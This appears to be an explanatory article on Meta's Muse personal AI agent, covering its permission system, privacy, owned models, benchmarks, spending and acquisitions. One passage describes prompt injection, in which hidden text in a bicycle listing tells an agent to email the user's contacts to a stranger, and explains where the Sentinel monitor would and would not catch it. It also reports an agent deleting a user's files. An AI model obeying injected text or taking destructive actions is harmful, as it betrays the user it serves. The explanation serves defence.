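Meta put several safeguards on this machine. The parent's passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them but not read them. A second agent, called Sentinel, runs separately from Muse and checks everything that Muse tries to send to the internet. If Muse tries to send a shop the family's address, Sentinel checks for a permission that covers it, according to SiliconANGLE. It can then allow the action, block it or refer the decision to the parent.

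Axios describes separate permissions for reading and writing, which can be limited to one task, service, transaction or period of time. The parent might let Muse read order confirmations in an email account but not send messages, or let it use one shop's account only until Saturday.

When Muse has found a bicycle, it asks for approval and then pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a card number that works only once, so the shop never sees the real one. Eligible purchases come with free returns. Afterwards, the parent can review a record of everything Muse did.

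Sentinel exists partly because Muse's model can be tricked. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* finds that the first Muse Spark behaves well in most respects, including low rates of deception, but lists prompt injection as a weakness. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read. A bicycle listing could contain invisible text telling any AI to email the user's contacts to a stranger, and the model might obey it. Sentinel should stop that email, because the parent never authorised it. It would have more trouble with a listing that persuades Muse to choose a worse bicycle, because the parent did ask Muse to buy a bicycle.

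Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step start approving things without reading them. Muse therefore asks before taking sensitive actions and goes ahead with low-risk ones that the person has already authorised. One Meta employee, Summer Yue, has publicly described how badly an agent can go wrong. Hers, which ran on the popular open-source software OpenClaw, deleted files from her Mac.

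### Privacy, and who pays for the shopping

Meta promises not to share people's conversations with Muse, or the data on its virtual computer, with its advertising systems. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) gives this promise prominence. It matters more for Meta than it would for a company that doesn't rely on targeted ads for its revenue. But many online shops report their sales to Meta so that it can measure and target ads, and the promise does not obviously cover those reports.

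Meta may also use people's conversations for training unless they opt out. At launch, it planned a confidential version for later in 2026, in which only the user would hold the key to the encrypted machine and "not even Meta" could open it. This implies that Meta can open the machine in the ordinary version.

Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, points out that agents that shop for people could disrupt the advertising Meta uses to pay for them. A parent who browses for a bicycle on Instagram sees ads from several shops. If Muse does the browsing, the parent sees one recommendation, and the shops have less reason to pay for ads.

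Subscriptions would have to grow enormously to make up for much of that. *What Muse Wonder and frontier AI means for Meta* (Nusca, 2026) reports that a Deutsche Bank analyst thought Muse could bring in about $36 billion a year by 2030, or up to 8% of Meta's revenue. Earning all of that from the $20 plan would take 150 million subscribers. Muse has a little over ten million monthly users, including those who pay nothing.

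### Owning the model

Muse and Manus do similar jobs, but Manus rented its models from other companies, while Muse runs on Meta's own.

Because Meta builds both the agent and its models, it can train the models for the agent. In Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a podcast interview with Zuckerberg and Wang, Zuckerberg said that Meta trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents", with particular attention to images and video. He has cameras in his gym, and Muse coaches him in mixed martial arts during the one-minute breaks between rounds. It picks still frames from the video, writes its own code to process them, and tells him when he has too much weight on his back leg. Manus could have written similar software, but if the models it rented had judged balance poorly, its engineers could only have waited for better ones.

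Meta also doesn't depend on its competitors for the most important part of its product, as Manus did.

But owning the model is extremely expensive. According to Wallace, Zuckerberg said a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build and about $15 billion a year to operate. At Claude Sonnet's list price, all the text that Manus had processed by December 2025 would have cost at most about $440 million, less than a thirtieth of one year's operating cost. The expense can make sense for Meta, which has billions of potential users and can also use the machines for its ads, but it would have made no sense for Manus.

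If Meta insists on its own models, it also gives up the chance to improve the product by renting a better model whenever another company releases one. (Its engineers do use other companies' models, and paying for them was one cause of Meta's rising costs in 2026.) Muse's success therefore depends on whether MSL can keep its models close to the best.

### How good is Muse Wonder?

Muse Wonder is larger and slower than Muse Spark. Meta trained it at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Developers pay $4 per million input tokens. The stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, was available only to subscribers of Muse Code, Meta's coding service. Neither version ran the Muse agent at launch. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta promises to give Wonder to paying Muse users first, and later to give everyone else specialised models developed with Wonder's help.

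Meta advertises two abilities in particular. "Active Memory" means the model carries facts from one conversation to another and brings them up when relevant. "Active Focus" means it keeps working on a difficult goal, tries another approach when one fails, and checks with the user before important actions. Meta measured each ability with special tests and also used outside benchmarks, such as one from the legal AI company Harvey that requires a model to produce legal documents from source material.

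The table compares one of Meta's own tests with an independent one.

| Test | Who ran it | Meta's model | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryBench | Meta | 85.6 (Wonder) | 81.5 | Not given | 81.4 |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | 56 (Wonder Full) | 58 | 56 | 53 |

The MemoryBench scores come from The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an article on an automated news site. MemoryBench is internal to Meta, and the section about it in Meta's technical documentation does not give the number of questions. A lead of 4.1 points could easily be luck if there were 200 questions, since it would amount to about eight of them, but would be hard to dismiss if there were 2,000. The site tried to run its own memory test but could not get access to Wonder, and the four other models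 it tested all scored 24 out of 24, so the test was too easy to rank them.

The Intelligence Index is better evidence, because Meta did not design it. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports that Meta's best model scored ahead of one from OpenAI, level with one from Anthropic and slightly behind another. Artificial Analysis called the new models "a material jump in intelligence" over Meta's earlier ones. *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a second testing firm, Vals, ranked Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other tests. Meta had a competitive model a year and a half after Llama 4 disappointed.

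High benchmark scores don't guarantee that a model is good in ordinary use. AI researchers call it "benchmaxxing" when a company trains a model so heavily for popular tests that it does better on them than on anything else. Meta is especially open to this suspicion because of how it advertised Llama 4.

Wang's division answered the complaint in its launch post by comparing Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on two sets of tasks, one similar to those it had focused on late in training and one it had not targeted. Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its score on the familiar ones would have predicted, based on Muse Spark's results. Meta says this is because Wonder started from a larger and stronger base model, so what it learned in later training carried over to more situations.

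The test is sensible and the result is encouraging, but Meta chose both sets of tasks and compared Wonder only with its own earlier model, Muse Spark. The experiment suggests that Wonder is less narrow than Muse Spark. It doesn't show whether Wonder is narrower than Claude or GPT-6, which a developer choosing between them would want to know.

### The money came before the model

Zuckerberg and Wang gave their account of this on the podcast Cheeky Pint, in an episode released on 12 October, the same day as Muse Wonder. They discussed what the podcast called "a complete talent reboot", in which Meta had replaced much of its AI team instead of adding to it, and how much they had spent before they knew whether the new team could build anything.

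Zuckerberg said that at the end of 2025, Meta's leaders were excited about MSL's progress but had not seen the models. They were about to spend "like $100 billion, $200 billion", and he asked Wang whether it was going to work. Wang said companies have to make decisions of this size long before they have proof. He called this "the opposite of Lean Startup", referring to the popular advice to test a cheap version of a product first.

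Wang said that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, took him aside many times at a gathering of executives in Hawaii and told him that the model had to work, because failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

Meta's public record supports the order of events in Zuckerberg's story. In January 2026 the company forecast capital expenditure of at least $115 billion for the year, and it released Muse Spark in April. The amount he gave is less precise, since he was speaking off the cuff and his range was $100 billion wide.

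Both men were promoting a product that day, and their success looks more impressive if the risk was terrifying. Meta could use the servers for its feeds and ads or rent them to other companies, as well as run Wang's models on them, so a weak Muse Spark would not have made them worthless. Li was still right to worry, because in December 2025 nobody could have counted on finding good customers to rent them.

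### How much of Muse did Meta buy?

The models owe a lot to Meta's 2025 hiring, which brought in Wang and Shengjia Zhao, MSL's chief scientist. Meta dates its overhaul to about August 2025, just after that burst of recruitment. It had produced Llama 4 before these people joined, and took a little over a year with them to produce a competitive model.

Wang deserves some of the credit as a recruiter and manager, but the results don't show how much Meta would have achieved with the same researchers and another boss. Meta also had more computing power in 2026 than it had for Llama 4, thousands of its AI staff joined before Wang, and a separate engineering unit worked alongside his to supply the models with better data.

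Manus's contribution is more doubtful, as there is no clear public evidence that its staff or code went into Muse. Meta's launch post does not mention Manus, but this is weak evidence that Manus played no part, because Meta had just finished undoing the purchase on China's orders and would hardly have wanted to credit the company.

Manus could have had some influence on Muse, since Meta and Manus kept their computer systems linked until about three months before Meta released Muse. The products are also similar. Both work in a browser on a virtual computer, keep working after the user closes the app, and ask before doing anything sensitive.

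But other agents also had these features, and much of Manus's design was already public. Manus was outside Wang's division, which built Muse. Manus's most likely contribution to Muse is general experience of what people want from an agent and where agents fail. Meta could have got much of that by watching competitors.

Zuckerberg said in the interview that he had tried out his martial arts coach on OpenClaw before Muse was working. OpenClaw took off early in 2026, so he was probably testing this free agent while Meta owned Manus, which it had bought for $2.5 billion. This is only an anecdote, but it doesn't suggest that Manus was central to his plans.

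### Moltbook

On 10 March 2026, while it still owned Manus, Meta bought another agent business, Moltbook. Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. Meta did not disclose the price. Moltbook's team joined MSL, and Meta spoke of finding new ways for agents to work for people and businesses.

Matt Schlicht had launched Moltbook less than six weeks earlier. An owner connects an agent, usually one that runs on OpenClaw, and the agent checks the forum about every half hour. Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents discussed philosophy or proposed forming a union. Many of these posts were less remarkable than they looked, because people could tell their agents what to post, and a Wired journalist showed that a human could post directly by copying the commands the agents used.

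The software was not much of an asset either. Schlicht said he had an AI assistant build the site and wrote none of the code himself. In February, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that a key left in the site's code gave anyone full access to its data, including private messages and 35,000 email addresses. They also found that Moltbook's 1.5 million agents belonged to 17,000 people, about 88 each. Moltbook fixed the leak within hours.

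Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had said before the purchase that he did not find Moltbook particularly interesting. The deal looks like an acqui-hire, in which Meta presumably paid for the team and perhaps for a head start on verifying whom an agent represents. Meta will face that problem if Muse succeeds. Muse can already negotiate for its owner, and when it haggles over a used car with another agent, each side needs to know that the other really acts for a buyer or a seller. Moltbook had owners claim their agents with a public post on X. This worked poorly, and by June only about 207,000 of the site's 2.9 million agents (7%) had a verified owner.

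Moltbook was still running in December 2026. Meta did not mention it when it introduced Muse, and so far the purchase of Moltbook seems to have mattered even less to the Muse agent than the purchase of Manus did.

### Wang's warning

In November 2026, after Anthropic's Claude solved a famous mathematical problem, Wang warned that superintelligence could leave humanity powerless or extinct. "We should not be okay with a handover of society to AI," he said. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits, or of a system a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. Meta reportedly supports an immediate ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors that do the same.

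This came six weeks after Meta described Muse Wonder as "a major leap toward personal superintelligence". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Meta's "personal superintelligence" is mainly an assistant that works for one user, and such an assistant can do tasks like buying a bicycle without redesigning itself.

Zuckerberg's position is harder to reconcile with the warning. In October, according to Forlini, he again rejected a joint slowdown by AI companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic had called for. Forlini calls this a weakest-link problem. If Meta alone refused to slow down, the other companies would have to speed up again or let Meta overtake them. Meta's refusal could prevent a slowdown that might reduce the risk Wang described.

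Someone can oppose a general slowdown and still want a ban on one dangerous kind of research. Such a ban would leave Meta free to release better versions of Muse. It might also hurt Meta less than its competitors, if they are further ahead in using AI to do AI research. That doesn't make Wang insincere, and it is unusual for a company's head of AI to talk about extinction. But he placed the danger far beyond Muse Wonder, so Meta can agree with his warning and still train its next model.
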